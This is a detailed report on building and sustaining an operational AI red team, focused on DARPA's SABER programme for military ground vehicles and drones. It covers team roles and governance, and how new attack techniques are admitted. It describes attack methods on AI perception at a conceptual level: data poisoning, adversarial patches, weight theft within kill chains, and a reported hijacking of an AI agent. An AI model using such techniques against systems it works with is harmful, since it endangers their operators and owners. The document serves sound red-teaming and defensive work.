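# Running an AI Red Team That Stays Current: Continuous Intake of New Attack Tools and Repeated Operational Assessment

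## What an operational AI red team is and what gap it fills

An AI red team has permission to attack its organisation's own AI systems as an adversary would, so that the organisation learns how those systems fail before an enemy does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the war games that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, and to the teams with which the US National Security Agency began probing classified computer systems in the 1980s. Operational AI red teaming applies this practice to AI on equipment in the field, under conditions close to real use. In 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, set out to build a model team of this kind under its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective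 Robustness).

SABER's first target is an unmanned ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain to a goal. Cameras, thermal imagers, lidar and radar feed a set of trained models, which locate the vehicle, classify what is around it and build a map. Planning software uses the map to decide which ground is passable and how fast to go. If the vehicle performs well on its test range but has never been attacked in the field, its record doesn't show what an attacker could do to it. The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives the example of an intruder who alters the stored data that developers use to retrain the perception models. The new model does worse in one particular environment "while still performing well on test ranges", so more driving on the same range would not reveal the damage.

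### The terms

The Blue team consists of the developers or operators of the system under attack. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) takes its definition of a red team from the US standards institute NIST. Under that definition, the two teams share an aim, because the red team attacks to show the defenders what harm an attack would do and which of their defences work. The system under test is the complete AI-enabled system, including its sensors, data pipeline and models. An operational assessment tests that system under conditions close to real use, with the red team acting as the adversary.

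A counter-AI technique is any method of making an AI component fail, mislead its user or reveal information. An AI attack effect occurs when a technique changes the AI's output in a way that degrades or denies the system's operation. An AI attack vector is the route to that effect. DARPA groups the vectors into four kinds: physical (changing the scene), adversarial AI (inputs computed to exploit the model), cyber, and electronic warfare (using electromagnetic energy to disturb sensors or signals). An AI kill chain is the sequence of steps, through one or more vectors, that produces the effect. For example, a red team might copy a model's weights (the numbers set during training) through a cyber intrusion, use them to design a printed patch, and lay the patch on the vehicle's route to make the vehicle slow down.

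SABER's rules require the effect to pass through the AI. The red team may use cyber means to alter sensor input so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also accepts a borderline case as an AI attack effect, in which the AI's output stays objectively correct but triggers a weakness in downstream code, provided the attack has the intended operational result. The team must consider effects on several sensors, which is much harder than fooling a single camera.

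The difficulty of an attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model or can reach. White-box access includes the model's architecture and parameters. HEART library's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, part of a testing toolkit's documentation, explains that a black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but can submit inputs and observe outputs. With enough well-chosen inputs, this attacker can approximate what a white-box attacker would calculate directly, so the number of queries becomes the critical constraint. Grey-box access means partial knowledge, though usage varies as to which part. The fourth and least familiar level is hidden-box access. When a bidder asked whether SABER's scenarios would extend to "no box", DARPA replied that they would extend to "hidden-box", a term missing from the solicitation's own table of definitions. It probably means that the attacker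 cannot even query the model, much like a soldier watching an enemy vehicle from a treeline.

### Where an adversary can interfere

A model on a vehicle is the final product of a long pipeline, and each stage can be attacked. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight points of attack on a diagram of such a pipeline. Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army lieutenant colonel who manages the SABER programme, drew the diagram for prospective bidders. The table below sorts his points by stage and fills in the deployment stage from DARPA's answers to bidders.

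| Stage | What happens there | Where an adversary could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The vehicle moves through terrain, light and weather | Change the scene to spoil future training data, or place a patch or trigger that misleads the finished model |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and other devices record the scene | Disturb a sensor directly, or corrupt the feed between sensor and data store |
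| Data store | Software ingests, stores and curates the recordings | Enter the database and plant false or altered examples |
| Training | Developers train, evaluate and package a model | Alter the model itself |
| Deployment | An orchestrator sends the model to the vehicle | Tamper with the software that delivers or runs the model |
| Inference | The model interprets live sensor data | Degrade the live feed, or probe the model for information about itself or its training data |

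Several of these openings matter mainly because they help with other attacks. Probing a model at the inference stage does no damage by itself, but the attacker can use what they learn to make a later physical attack more effective.

### Why laboratory results do not settle field risk

According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, researchers showed as early as 2014 that whoever controls a model's input can manipulate the model. Later work added data poisoning, physical patches that evade detection, and model theft. The researchers mostly worked in simulation or in closely controlled physical settings, and they often assumed white-box access. They also tended to leave out how an attacker would obtain the weights or get malicious input into the system.

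In the field, both assumptions weaken. A patch that fools a classifier in a still photograph must keep working as the light, weather and glare change, as the vehicle's movement changes the distance and viewing angle, and after the sensor processes the image. The attacker may also know very little about the model. DARPA therefore treats the published results as a large upper bound on what attacks achieve, and calls it an open question whether attacks in practice come close to it.

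That seems right for a single attack used unchanged outside the laboratory, but it is less clear for a kill chain. An attacker who copies the weights through a cyber intrusion gains the knowledge that laboratory researchers assumed the attacker had, and attacks through several vectors at once might do more harm than any one alone. Bastian told bidders that no existing work had coupled physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare attacks in this way. If so, laboratory figures could overstate the danger of each technique and still understate the danger to the whole system.

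SABER is designed to address the access problem, but DARPA's documents are ambiguous about what access the red team starts with. According to the solicitation, the red team receives no credentials, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before it attacks. But DARPA told bidders that it plans trials at all four access levels, including white-box. The starting access will presumably differ between trials, and any result will mean little unless its access level is reported.

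### Why one test is not enough

The results of even a good field test become outdated. Developers retrain perception models on new data, so the model that a red team attacked in spring may not be the one on the vehicle in autumn, and each retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the data. New attacks also appear in the meantime. Operating conditions change too, and they differ between field settings as well as between the laboratory and the field. A ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths and carries its own lights, while a drone moves freely in three dimensions, relies on ambient light and may be attacked from any direction.

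Majumdar and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a maintenance perspective: a system's performance typically degrades as conditions drift from those assumed in training, so red teaming has to be ongoing. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, likewise favours continuous testing over a single approval test under nominal conditions. Its example is OpenSBT, an open-source tool that searches simulated driving for situations in which a system fails. OpenSBT's developers validated it on automatic emergency braking with the car-parts maker DENSO. Applying the same search to jammed or spoofed drones is so far only a suggestion. None of these works measures how quickly a red-team result expires. The case for repetition rests on strong reasoning about how systems change, but that reasoning doesn't establish how often a team should repeat its assessment.

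The US Defense Department's guidance for ordinary computer security, which Bastian cites, has six phases, beginning with understanding the security requirements and ending with a full adversarial assessment. For AI security, he could fill in only the first three, and those weakly. Requirements and attack surfaces existed as concepts, and the search for vulnerabilities happened in isolation. He also wrote that a future team would lack adequate tools, worked-out procedures for kill chains, a testing ground, and any organisation with proper guidelines for certifying and employing it.

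DARPA has described this gap in stronger and weaker terms. According to Bastian's slides, operational AI red teaming "does not exist". DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), an early notice about SABER, refers to "no known reported ecosystem", and the programme's web page describes a "limited ability" to assess deployed systems. The cautious versions are easier to defend because classified work would leave no public trace and DARPA was making the case for its own programme.

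### SABER's aim, scope and status

DARPA announced SABER on 29 January 2025. *Future Program* (2025), the original notice, proposed an exemplary AI red team that could "continuously integrate and employ emerging counter-AI techniques and tools", and a sustainable model for an "evergreen" red-teaming process. The word "evergreen" was still there in a revision the next day, but not in the March text on SAM Daily (2025), a site that republishes federal contract notices. That text was otherwise much the same, but mentioned only a "sustainable model". The change may just be editing, since Bastian's slides of 12 March, the date of the solicitation, still include continuous integration of new techniques as a goal.

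SABER's formal hypothesis is narrower than its goal of an "evergreen" red team. The hypothesis is that a red team using state-of-the-art techniques and tools to carry out new kill chains can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. Confirming this would show the value of the tools but leave open whether the team would stay effective after funding ended. A 24-month programme can provide only limited evidence about the years that follow.

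DARPA also limited SABER to discriminative AI, models that classify or detect rather than generate text or images, because it expected them to be widely used in near-term military systems. SABER concentrates on ground vehicles and drones that could be in service within one to three years. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian added that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting the older kind of machine learning on battlefield systems. The choice is reasonable for a vehicle's perception, but it leaves out language models, which armed forces now use. CBS News (2026) reported that African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, included trials of an armed robot and armed drones, and that staff there queried battlefield data through Project Maven, a Pentagon system whose interface relies on a large language model. A team modeled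 on SABER could contribute nothing to an assessment of that interface, although DARPA allows that some experience with language models might transfer to work on discriminative AI.

The work started later than planned. DARPA had told bidders to expect a kickoff in early November 2025, but the first known contracts date from 1 February 2026. BAE Systems holds one worth $3,888,370, according to the award notice, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin holds another, worth up to $4,699,075 and running to 31 January 2028, according to a record on a contract-tracking site, HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*, which also lists 51 bids for the competition. On 4 May 2026 Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract for physical-world attack techniques, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner,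 but gave no start date. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) mentioned that more contracts might follow. As of early October 2026, no further award is publicly known and no results from SABER have been published. The lack of news is weak evidence about how the work is going. DARPA's schedule has the first exercise beginning in the fifth month, which would be about June 2026 if the schedule started with the February contracts. The agency must also approve any publication in advance, and much of the programme is classified Secret. SABER shows how a capable agency thinks such a team should work, but there is no evidence yet that the team works.

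### The charge that AI red teaming has become too narrow

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking that questioned a plan's assumptions from the start, but in AI has shrunk to hunting for flaws in finished generative models. They want red teams to examine the whole system through seven stages of its life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for instance, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Testing the model is one part of this work, and a further layer covers how models, people and organisations affect one another.

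Bastian shares part of the complaint. He told SIGNAL Media that assessment of these systems has "been overly focused on the model", when the operational environment, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between them are all open to attack. SABER therefore covers the data, development and deployment stages, draws on several kinds of expertise, and works outdoors on complete systems. It also takes people into account to some extent, because DARPA intends to judge the red team partly by its effect on the decisions of a human who supervises the system.

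SABER does not address the rest of the critique. The red team receives systems that others have already designed and built, so it has no occasion to ask whether a vehicle should depend on AI perception at all. Bidders could assume that the vehicles and drones operate independently, which leaves out failures that arise when several autonomous systems interact. Repair is also outside the programme's scope, despite the word "Securing" in its name and press accounts of it as a defence project. DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense" and that the Blue team would receive feedback, but that making it more robust was not part of the programme. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as performative unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the faults and checks the fixes. By that standard, SABER's value depends on what the Blue teams do with the feedback, which DARPA has not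 included in what it will measure.

The narrower design has an advantage, because anyone can check whether a team has lowered a vehicle's average speed. It is hard to think of a comparable test for how well a red team has challenged an organisation's assumptions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* is a conceptual paper and contains no trial in which the broader approach found faults that a narrower one missed. It is also aimed mostly at the testing of generative models, which SABER excludes. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer cleanly to AI, whose behaviour is probabilistic. This doubt applies to SABER as much as to their own proposal.

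## Setting up the team: roles, authority and independence

An organisation setting up an AI red team has to decide who builds the attack techniques, who combines them into a toolkit, who carries out the attacks, who supplies the target and who judges the result. A small team could do almost all of this itself. For SABER, DARPA gave most of these jobs to separate groups, but had the same group carry out the attacks and judge the result.

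### How SABER divides the work

DARPA calls the groups "technical teams" and numbers them, as in the table below.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main work | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique developers (TT1.1) | Several contractors | Build attack techniques and tools | All their work, to the integrator |
| Integrator (TT1.2) | One contractor | Combines the techniques into one toolkit | The toolkit, to the technique developers and the government team |
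| System owners (TT2) | Research teams already working for DARPA or other government bodies | Supply the vehicle or drone and support the trials | General information about the system |
| Government team (TT3) | Government experts, national laboratories and research centres that work mainly for the government | Plans the exercises, devises tactics, attacks and measures the effect | Its own techniques to the integrator, feedback to the contractors, and written tactics and lessons for later users |

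A company could lead a bid to be a technique developer or the integrator, but not both. DARPA gave no extra credit to bidders who offered every skill, and told one that a team with only offensive cyber techniques could compete. It planned to combine the skills itself, and said the competition was for deciding "who to hire". Public sources only partly show which company got which role. Kitware's work on physical attacks is consistent with being a technique developer, but Military & Aerospace Electronics did not give BAE Systems' role, and the record of Lockheed Martin's award on BidPulsar, a contract-listing site, contains only the programme's name. No public award record identifies the integrator, whose work the rest of the red team depends on.

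The groups within the red team share everything. Suppose a technique developer produces a glare-resistant printing material, one of the examples in the solicitation. The integrator adds it to the toolkit so the software can design a patch suited to the material's colours and the vehicle's viewing angles. The government team decides where the patch belongs in a kill chain, lays it on the course and records what the vehicle does. It then tells the technique developer, who has two or three months to improve the material before the next experiment, what went wrong.

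Much less passes between the red team and the blue team. The red team receives general information about the system, and DARPA varies the amount to study the effect of access. The red team learns from its own attacks, but DARPA ruled out any "back-and-forth with the Blue Team". DARPA intends to test poisoned pipelines, but it would not guarantee that the system owners would retrain their model on data the red team had poisoned. This makes the exercise more realistic, since a real attacker gets no such guarantee, but a week of trials may end before anyone learns whether the poisoning would have worked.

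### Why the vendors do not run their own tools

DARPA's answers to bidders make the order of work fairly clear: developers build the techniques, the integrator integrates them, and the government team uses the result and leads on tactics. DARPA does not explain why it kept vendors out of the last step, but several reasons seem likely. A company that has built an attack wants it to succeed and may pick conditions that suit it. A separate operator can compare rival techniques on equal terms and drop the weak ones. The arrangement also tests whether anyone except the inventor can make a technique work. A technique that only its inventor can use is of little value to a team that has to carry on after the contracts end.

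In practice the separation is looser than this. Technique developers are supposed to attend all seven days of each experiment, and DARPA advised them that it would help if they could deliver attacks themselves "in some capacity". DARPA's briefing slides list using the tools as a job for both the contractors and the government team. The government team also develops its own techniques, so it may be choosing between a contractor's work and its own when it decides what to use in the field.

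The weaker point in the design is the judging, because the government team both carries out the attacks and measures their operational impact. DARPA acknowledges that ARTE, the programme's score for damage, time and cost, most directly measures this same team's performance. There is little room for generous marking in average vehicle speed, but much more in the weights for damage, time and cost and in how the raw figures are scaled. DARPA will settle the scaling only after the first round of trials, and it does not say who will choose the scaling or the weights. Someone outside the attacking team could easily do so, which would make the scores more credible.

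DARPA also has ties to both sides, since it pays the red team's contractors and some of the system owners are its own existing research teams. One bidder's question assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme on off-road driving, and DARPA's reply did not correct this. There is no sign that these ties have softened any assessment, but DARPA has an interest in both the vehicle and the red team looking good, so a permanent team would need a more neutral sponsor.

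### The four gaps

DARPA described gaps to bidders in four areas: technology, processes, places and people. SABER's structure directly addresses the first two. The contractors are to supply the missing tools, and the government team is to work out tactics in the field and write them down.

DARPA used "places" to mean a testing ground where a team can attack a system physically, digitally and through its networks at once. SABER uses borrowed sites. Bidders had to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York, where the government team would provide a shared network and computing equipment for each week-long experiment. The solicitation does not require a permanent range, so a successor team might have to find its own.

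The gap in people is the easiest to overstate. DARPA claims that no organisation in the Defense Department has "proper guidelines to certify, accredit and employ" AI red teams, which is narrower than claiming that none could certify or use such teams. The department has certified cyber red teams for many years, and its current instruction on them was 14 months old when DARPA made the claim, but it seems to lack criteria for AI. SABER should produce experienced people and a written account of what they learned, but the solicitation does not require anyone to draft a certification standard. The intended recipients of SABER's work include US Cyber Command and the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, and either would be well placed to write one.

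### Two working models of repeated red teaming

The US military and financial regulators in Britain and the European Union have already had to decide who may attack an important system, on whose orders and how often. The military certifies its cyber red teams, and the regulators have testers attack banks at intervals, imitating real criminals and hostile states.

The military arrangement is about 20 years old. An early directive from the US Department of Defense (DoD) told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a certification programme for red teams. As the system developed, the NSA certified that a team was competent, and a military command (Strategic Command at first, later Cyber Command) accredited it to operate on the department's networks. Teams had to requalify about every three years. In January 2024, the department issued Instruction 8585.01 (DoD, 2024), which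 set up a department-wide cyber assessment programme. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, the instruction defines what cyber red teams may do, assigns the job of validating their skills, and makes named officials responsible for weighing the risks of each assessment. Nextgov's *Pentagon's cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) described it as closing known gaps in how the department governed the teams.

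The Bank of England began the practice for banks in 2014 with CBEST. UK regulators ask a financial firm to undergo a test, and the firm hires one accredited company to study who would plausibly attack it and how, and another to carry out attacks of that kind on its live systems. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Both relied more on regulators' persuasion than on a specific legal duty. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select. Detailed rules followed in the summer of 2025, and the European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU to match, so it is now a manual for meeting the legal duty. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the bank's own defenders do not know about it.

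| | US military cyber red teams | CBEST (UK) | DORA and TIBER-EU (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the test | Acquisition rules call for an adversarial assessment of new systems; commanders can ask for others | Financial regulators | The law, for firms that a public authority selects |
| Who may perform it | Teams with NSA certification and military accreditation | Accredited outside companies | Outside testers who meet criteria in the law; in-house testers if the authority approves, but never at the largest banks |
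| How often | At set points in a system's development; the teams requalify about every three years | When the regulator decides | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| Who sees the result | The system's managers and the department's test officials | The firm and its regulators | The firm in full; the authority receives a summary and a repair plan, then certifies that the test took place |

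The military re-examines the team at fixed intervals, but the timing of each test depends on the system's progress towards service. DORA sets a fixed interval between tests of the same bank and requires the testers to be checked again each time. An AI red team meant to last for years would need both regular re-examination and regular testing, because its skills and findings both go out of date. DORA's three-year interval would be long for a perception model that its developers retrain every few months. SABER's exercises fit four experiments into nine months, but SABER is a research programme funded to do little else.

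European regulators also separate two jobs that SABER combines. Even when a bank uses its own staff as attackers, DORA requires an outside company to supply the intelligence on likely adversaries, so the attackers can't invent an adversary that suits them. In SABER, the government team both devises the tactics and carries them out. DARPA guards against vendors who favour their own tools, while the bank regulators guard against testers who choose an easy or showy scenario. An AI red team could adopt both safeguards.

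Certification is harder to copy, because a certifying body needs some agreed idea of good work. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that people from government, companies and universities at a December 2024 workshop accepted that AI red teaming had no established best practices. CSET thought it would be extremely valuable to be able to say that one system had been red-teamed well compared with another, which implies that nobody could yet do so with confidence. An authority could certify today that an AI red team handles secrets properly, works within its orders and doesn't damage equipment by accident. It would struggle to certify that the team is good at deceiving a perception model, and people might easily mistake a certificate that covered only conduct for proof of that skill.

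### In-house, external and mixed teams

The bank rules treat the choice between in-house and outside testers as a matter of trust, but it also affects what the testers can access and what the work costs. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account by an AI company of its own practice, though it is almost two years old and concerns generative models. It recommends internal teams for the early stages, when the company is still working out where to look, and for cases where intellectual property or legal concerns rule out outsiders. The paper's case for outside testers is that they bring knowledge the company lacks, in fields such as medicine and regional politics, and that their independence reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

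The independence of such testers depends on how much the company decides before they arrive. At OpenAI, internal staff usually made the first choice of areas to test, and the company chose the testers and the version of the model they saw. Testers who receive an early model without safety measures can discover what it is capable of, but their findings may be obsolete by release. Testing the released product shows testers exactly what users see, but by then users already have it. According to CSET, companies' predictions of what might go wrong determine who is on the team and what it looks for, so the testers can overlook the same risks the company does.

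Ahmad and colleagues also describe drawbacks that an organisation might not expect. External campaigns take more time and money than some smaller organisations can spare. An outsider who learns a working attack may leak it. Outsiders with early access to a model may also gain an advantage over their competitors in research or business, a problem the paper calls "picking early winners". Military contractors could gain a similar advantage, since a company that has spent two years attacking a drone knows a lot about what the drone's makers will want to buy next.

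Since then, government bodies have taken on some of this work. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers had first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The government testers combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company's own account of a success can't show how often outside testers find nothing, but in this case they found a working attack using flaws that insiders had dismissed.

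Under DORA, a bank that has permission to use in-house testers must still bring in outside testers for at least every third test. The in-house team knows the systems and probably costs less per test, and the outsiders periodically point out what it has stopped noticing. The largest banks must use outsiders every time, presumably because their failure would do the most harm to everyone else.

SABER is also a mixed team, with government staff leading contractors. It is well separated from the engineers whose system it attacks, but much less so from its sponsor. Secrecy makes outsiders hard to bring in. A lead contractor needs at least three managers who are US citizens with Secret clearances, and a plan for approved premises and computers within 90 days of the award. When a bidder suggested having a crowd of remote testers work through a small cleared group, DARPA replied that on-site work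 would make this difficult. So the people most likely to bring a new perspective, such as academics who publish new attacks, can contribute research between exercises but mostly can't take part in them. A defence ministry that wants outsiders to challenge its work regularly may have to clear a second group in advance and keep it separate from the first.

### Should AI red teams grow out of cyber red teams?

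If the Pentagon's existing certification could be extended to cover AI, much of the institutional work would already be done. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make the general case for this in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Several of them work at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that AI red teaming should count as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, and that either an existing cyber team should add people who understand AI or an AI team should add people who understand security.

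A review of 69 papers on cyber red teaming and 99 on AI red teaming found that none of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or breaking in through ordinary software. In these papers, each group carried out only part of an attack. Much cyber red teaming is never published, though, so the two groups' work may overlap more in practice.

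Attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness is in the AI or in the software around it, so a red team that tests only one of the two imitates them poorly. Sinha and colleagues add that cyber red teams have already adapted their methods to the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices, and that extending those methods again would take less work than rebuilding them for AI.

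Rules of engagement are the best example of a practice that an AI red team could adopt unchanged. The system's owner and the red team agree these terms in advance. The owner defines the scope, the adversary to imitate and the kind of evidence it wants, and gives the testers legal protection. The testers promise to stay within bounds, and the two sides agree who will notify others affected by any flaw. AI testing has often lacked such terms. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often fail to protect good-faith security researchers. They also describe how researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data. OpenAI blocked the method, but Google later released models with the same weakness. SABER has at least some of these terms in place. For example, DARPA has ruled out cyber attacks on the Blue team's command-and-control systems.

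Cyber teams would have much to learn in return. An ordinary software flaw usually comes from an isolated mistake that a small change to the code will fix. AI models can fail in rare conditions that nobody thought to test, and their developers often can't say why. Some weaknesses have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied inputs that fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress on making the classifiers robust. Sinha and colleagues argue that security specialists already handle weaknesses like these, such as Spectre (a family of flaws in modern processors), by blocking particular exploits and adding layers of protection.

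Opponents of the merger argue that AI is fundamentally different from software. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. CSET's workshop summary partly supports them, finding that terms borrowed from cybersecurity fit AI imperfectly and that people disagree about what it means to "break" a model. That disagreement matters less for SABER, because a vehicle that slows down has clearly been affected.

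Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and cybersecurity, and that components which are safe separately can be vulnerable in combination. This is a strong argument for putting both kinds of expertise in one team, but a weaker one for making cybersecurity the parent discipline, particularly for machines in the field. DARPA asked bidders for skills in high-quality printing, light projection and electronic warfare, and wanted an integrator who could make attacks designed in simulation work outdoors. It also encouraged bidders to find partners in robotics and computer vision. A cyber red team has no special advantage in most of these areas. It may therefore be sensible to adopt cyber red teaming's authority, rules of engagement and vetting, but recruit people with the skills to carry out the attacks from any field.

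Nobody has published a trial comparing a cyber team that added AI specialists with a team built for AI from the start. SABER won't make that comparison, because its baseline is the same government team working with existing tools. Any improvement will reflect the new tools and the team's growing experience, so how best to staff such a team will remain a matter of judgement.

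## Finding new attack techniques and deciding which to admit

A red team needs a steady supply of attacks worth trying. The early SABER notice on SAM Daily asked for contractors who could survey, evaluate, select and develop techniques, and the solicitation kept those tasks. DARPA's public documents give no rules for the selection. A two-year programme can manage without such rules because the choice of contractors determines most of its toolkit, but a longer-running team needs them because researchers publish far more attacks than anyone could try on a real vehicle.

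Intake is how a team finds a technique, tests it and admits it to the toolkit. The table below lists seven proposed gates, which draw on what DARPA asked of SABER's bidders and how public catalogues sort their entries.

| Gate | Evidence required | Who decides | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A traceable source and a rough description | Any team member | The team never hears of a useful attack |
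| Screen | A plan for using the technique, the access it needs, and its expected effect, time and cost | Two reviewers with different skills | A wrong pass wastes a week or two of work; a wrong rejection hides a usable attack |
| Reproduce | The same effect on a model the team controls, achieved by someone other than the inventor | The engineer who repeated the attack | A wrong pass wastes scarce time outdoors; a clumsy repeat kills a good technique |
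| Field test | An effect on the complete system, outdoors, under recorded conditions | The operators who will use the technique | The team trusts an attack that works only in good light, or drops one after a few unlucky runs |
| Admit | Written procedures, safety limits and known conditions of failure | The head of the red team, with the test site's safety officer | A dud gives the system's owner false comfort; an unsafe tool damages equipment |
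| Review | Results from recent assessments | The red team and one outside reviewer | Stale attacks fill the toolkit |
| Retire | Repeated failure, or a cheaper technique that does the same job | The same reviewers | The team cannot repeat an old attack when the old weakness returns |

Each candidate costs more to examine as it moves from screening to the field test, so a team saves money by rejecting weak ones early. But the team has the least evidence at the early stages, so early rejections are the most likely to be mistaken.

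### Where candidates come from

Research papers often describe an attack before anyone uses it, but they are weak evidence that the attack works in the field. According to DARPA, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. A paper alone is enough reason to open a file on a technique, but not to test it on a range.

Several catalogues sort the attacks found in papers and incidents. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, which lists the goals of attackers on AI systems, the techniques that serve each goal, and case studies. Its updates used to be irregular. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) has entries in 18 separate months between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a move to monthly releases and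 a new type of rapid report on major incidents.

ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 that November, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. An undated page from EC-Council, a training company, gives a count of 170, which probably includes sub-techniques.

NIST publishes a slower-moving taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, known until now as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by learning method, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reported that the first edition came out in January 2024 and the second in March 2025. A third, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), appeared as a draft on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy is useful for agreeing on terms, but with gaps of 14 and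 20 months between releases, it is too slow to be a source of news.

The new draft has a new series number, SP 2400-102, and covers the security of "SI systems". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence". A red team with an alert for "AI 100-2" could easily have missed the new edition.

Two more catalogues cover ordinary computer security, which matters when a kill chain begins with a cyber intrusion. MITRE ATT&CK records techniques that intruders have used. PR3TACK, created by Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian, lists plausible techniques that nobody has yet seen in use. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026) describes it as an early version whose value will depend on what people submit.

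| Catalogue | Latest known edition | How often it changes | Main use in intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Version 5.4.0 (February 2026) is the latest number in the vendor's guide; monthly releases should have overtaken it | Monthly since spring 2026 | Finding techniques and judging how far others have proved them |
| NIST taxonomy | Final edition March 2025; draft November 2026 | Every one to two years | Describing attacks in common terms |
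| MITRE ATT&CK | Version 20 (October 2026) | Every April and October | Cyber steps in a kill chain |
| PR3TACK | Version 0.1 (reported July 2026) | No published schedule | Cyber techniques that attackers may adopt later |

The two AI catalogues are becoming less useful to a team that attacks vehicles. All 15 techniques that ATLAS added in September 2025 concern AI agents, language models or the data services around them. NIST (2026) says its new draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that acts through software tools. SABER excludes generative AI, so a team built on its model would have to follow research in robotics, computer vision and electronic warfare directly. If the team relied on catalogues alone, it might see no new entries in its field for a year and conclude that no new attacks had appeared.

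Incident records are the best evidence that an adversary would bother to use a technique, but they often lack the detail needed to reproduce it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop were concerned that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. The workshop's recommendations included common formats for recording incidents, and NIST plans to look at how organisations share incident records. Attacks on military systems will often be secret, so a defence team would need its own arrangement to get records from the units that operate the equipment.

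A government can also ask outsiders for techniques. DARPA published notice DARPA-SN-25-28, *Request for Information* (DARPA, 2025), on 17 January 2025, with replies due by 28 February. It asked for ways to assess AI systems at all four access levels, across the whole development pipeline, and with attention to the particular features of each platform, such as its environment and mix of sensors. Washington Technology's *DARPA looking for tools to test AI* (2025) lists four areas of interest: red-teaming frameworks, cyber methods, electronic warfare, and the manufacture of physical objects that deceive AI. CDO Magazine's *DARPA Seeks Industry Input on Tools to Assess AI Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that companies, universities, government-sponsored laboratories and individuals could reply.

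Such a request can turn up unpublished tools, but the replies come from people with something to sell. It also works only if the right people see it, and DARPA filed this one under the industry code for biotechnology research, which may have hidden it from firms that search by code. DARPA told SABER's bidders that it had learned about existing tools from the replies, but they can't have shaped the solicitation much, because it came out only 12 days after the deadline for replies. A permanent team could repeat the request every year and add the tools it finds to its candidates for screening.

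### What a candidate must show at screening

DARPA required everyone proposing to develop an attack technique to submit a concept of operation, which explains how the technology would produce an AI attack effect in practice. One example in the solicitation is a device whose emissions subtly alter what several sensors record. A useful concept of operation for this device would specify where it would be placed, how it would get there, how long it must run, and what the targeted vehicle should do as a result. Many laboratory attacks would fail this requirement because their inventors never had to consider how to deliver them in the field.

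The screener then asks what access the attack needs. DARPA favoured bidders with experience of grey-, black- and hidden-box attacks, but the screener should not reject every white-box technique, because an earlier step in the kill chain might supply the model's weights. A white-box technique should pass if someone can name that step and estimate the resources it would take. Techniques that only gather information should not be rejected for doing no damage themselves, since a later step may use what they find.

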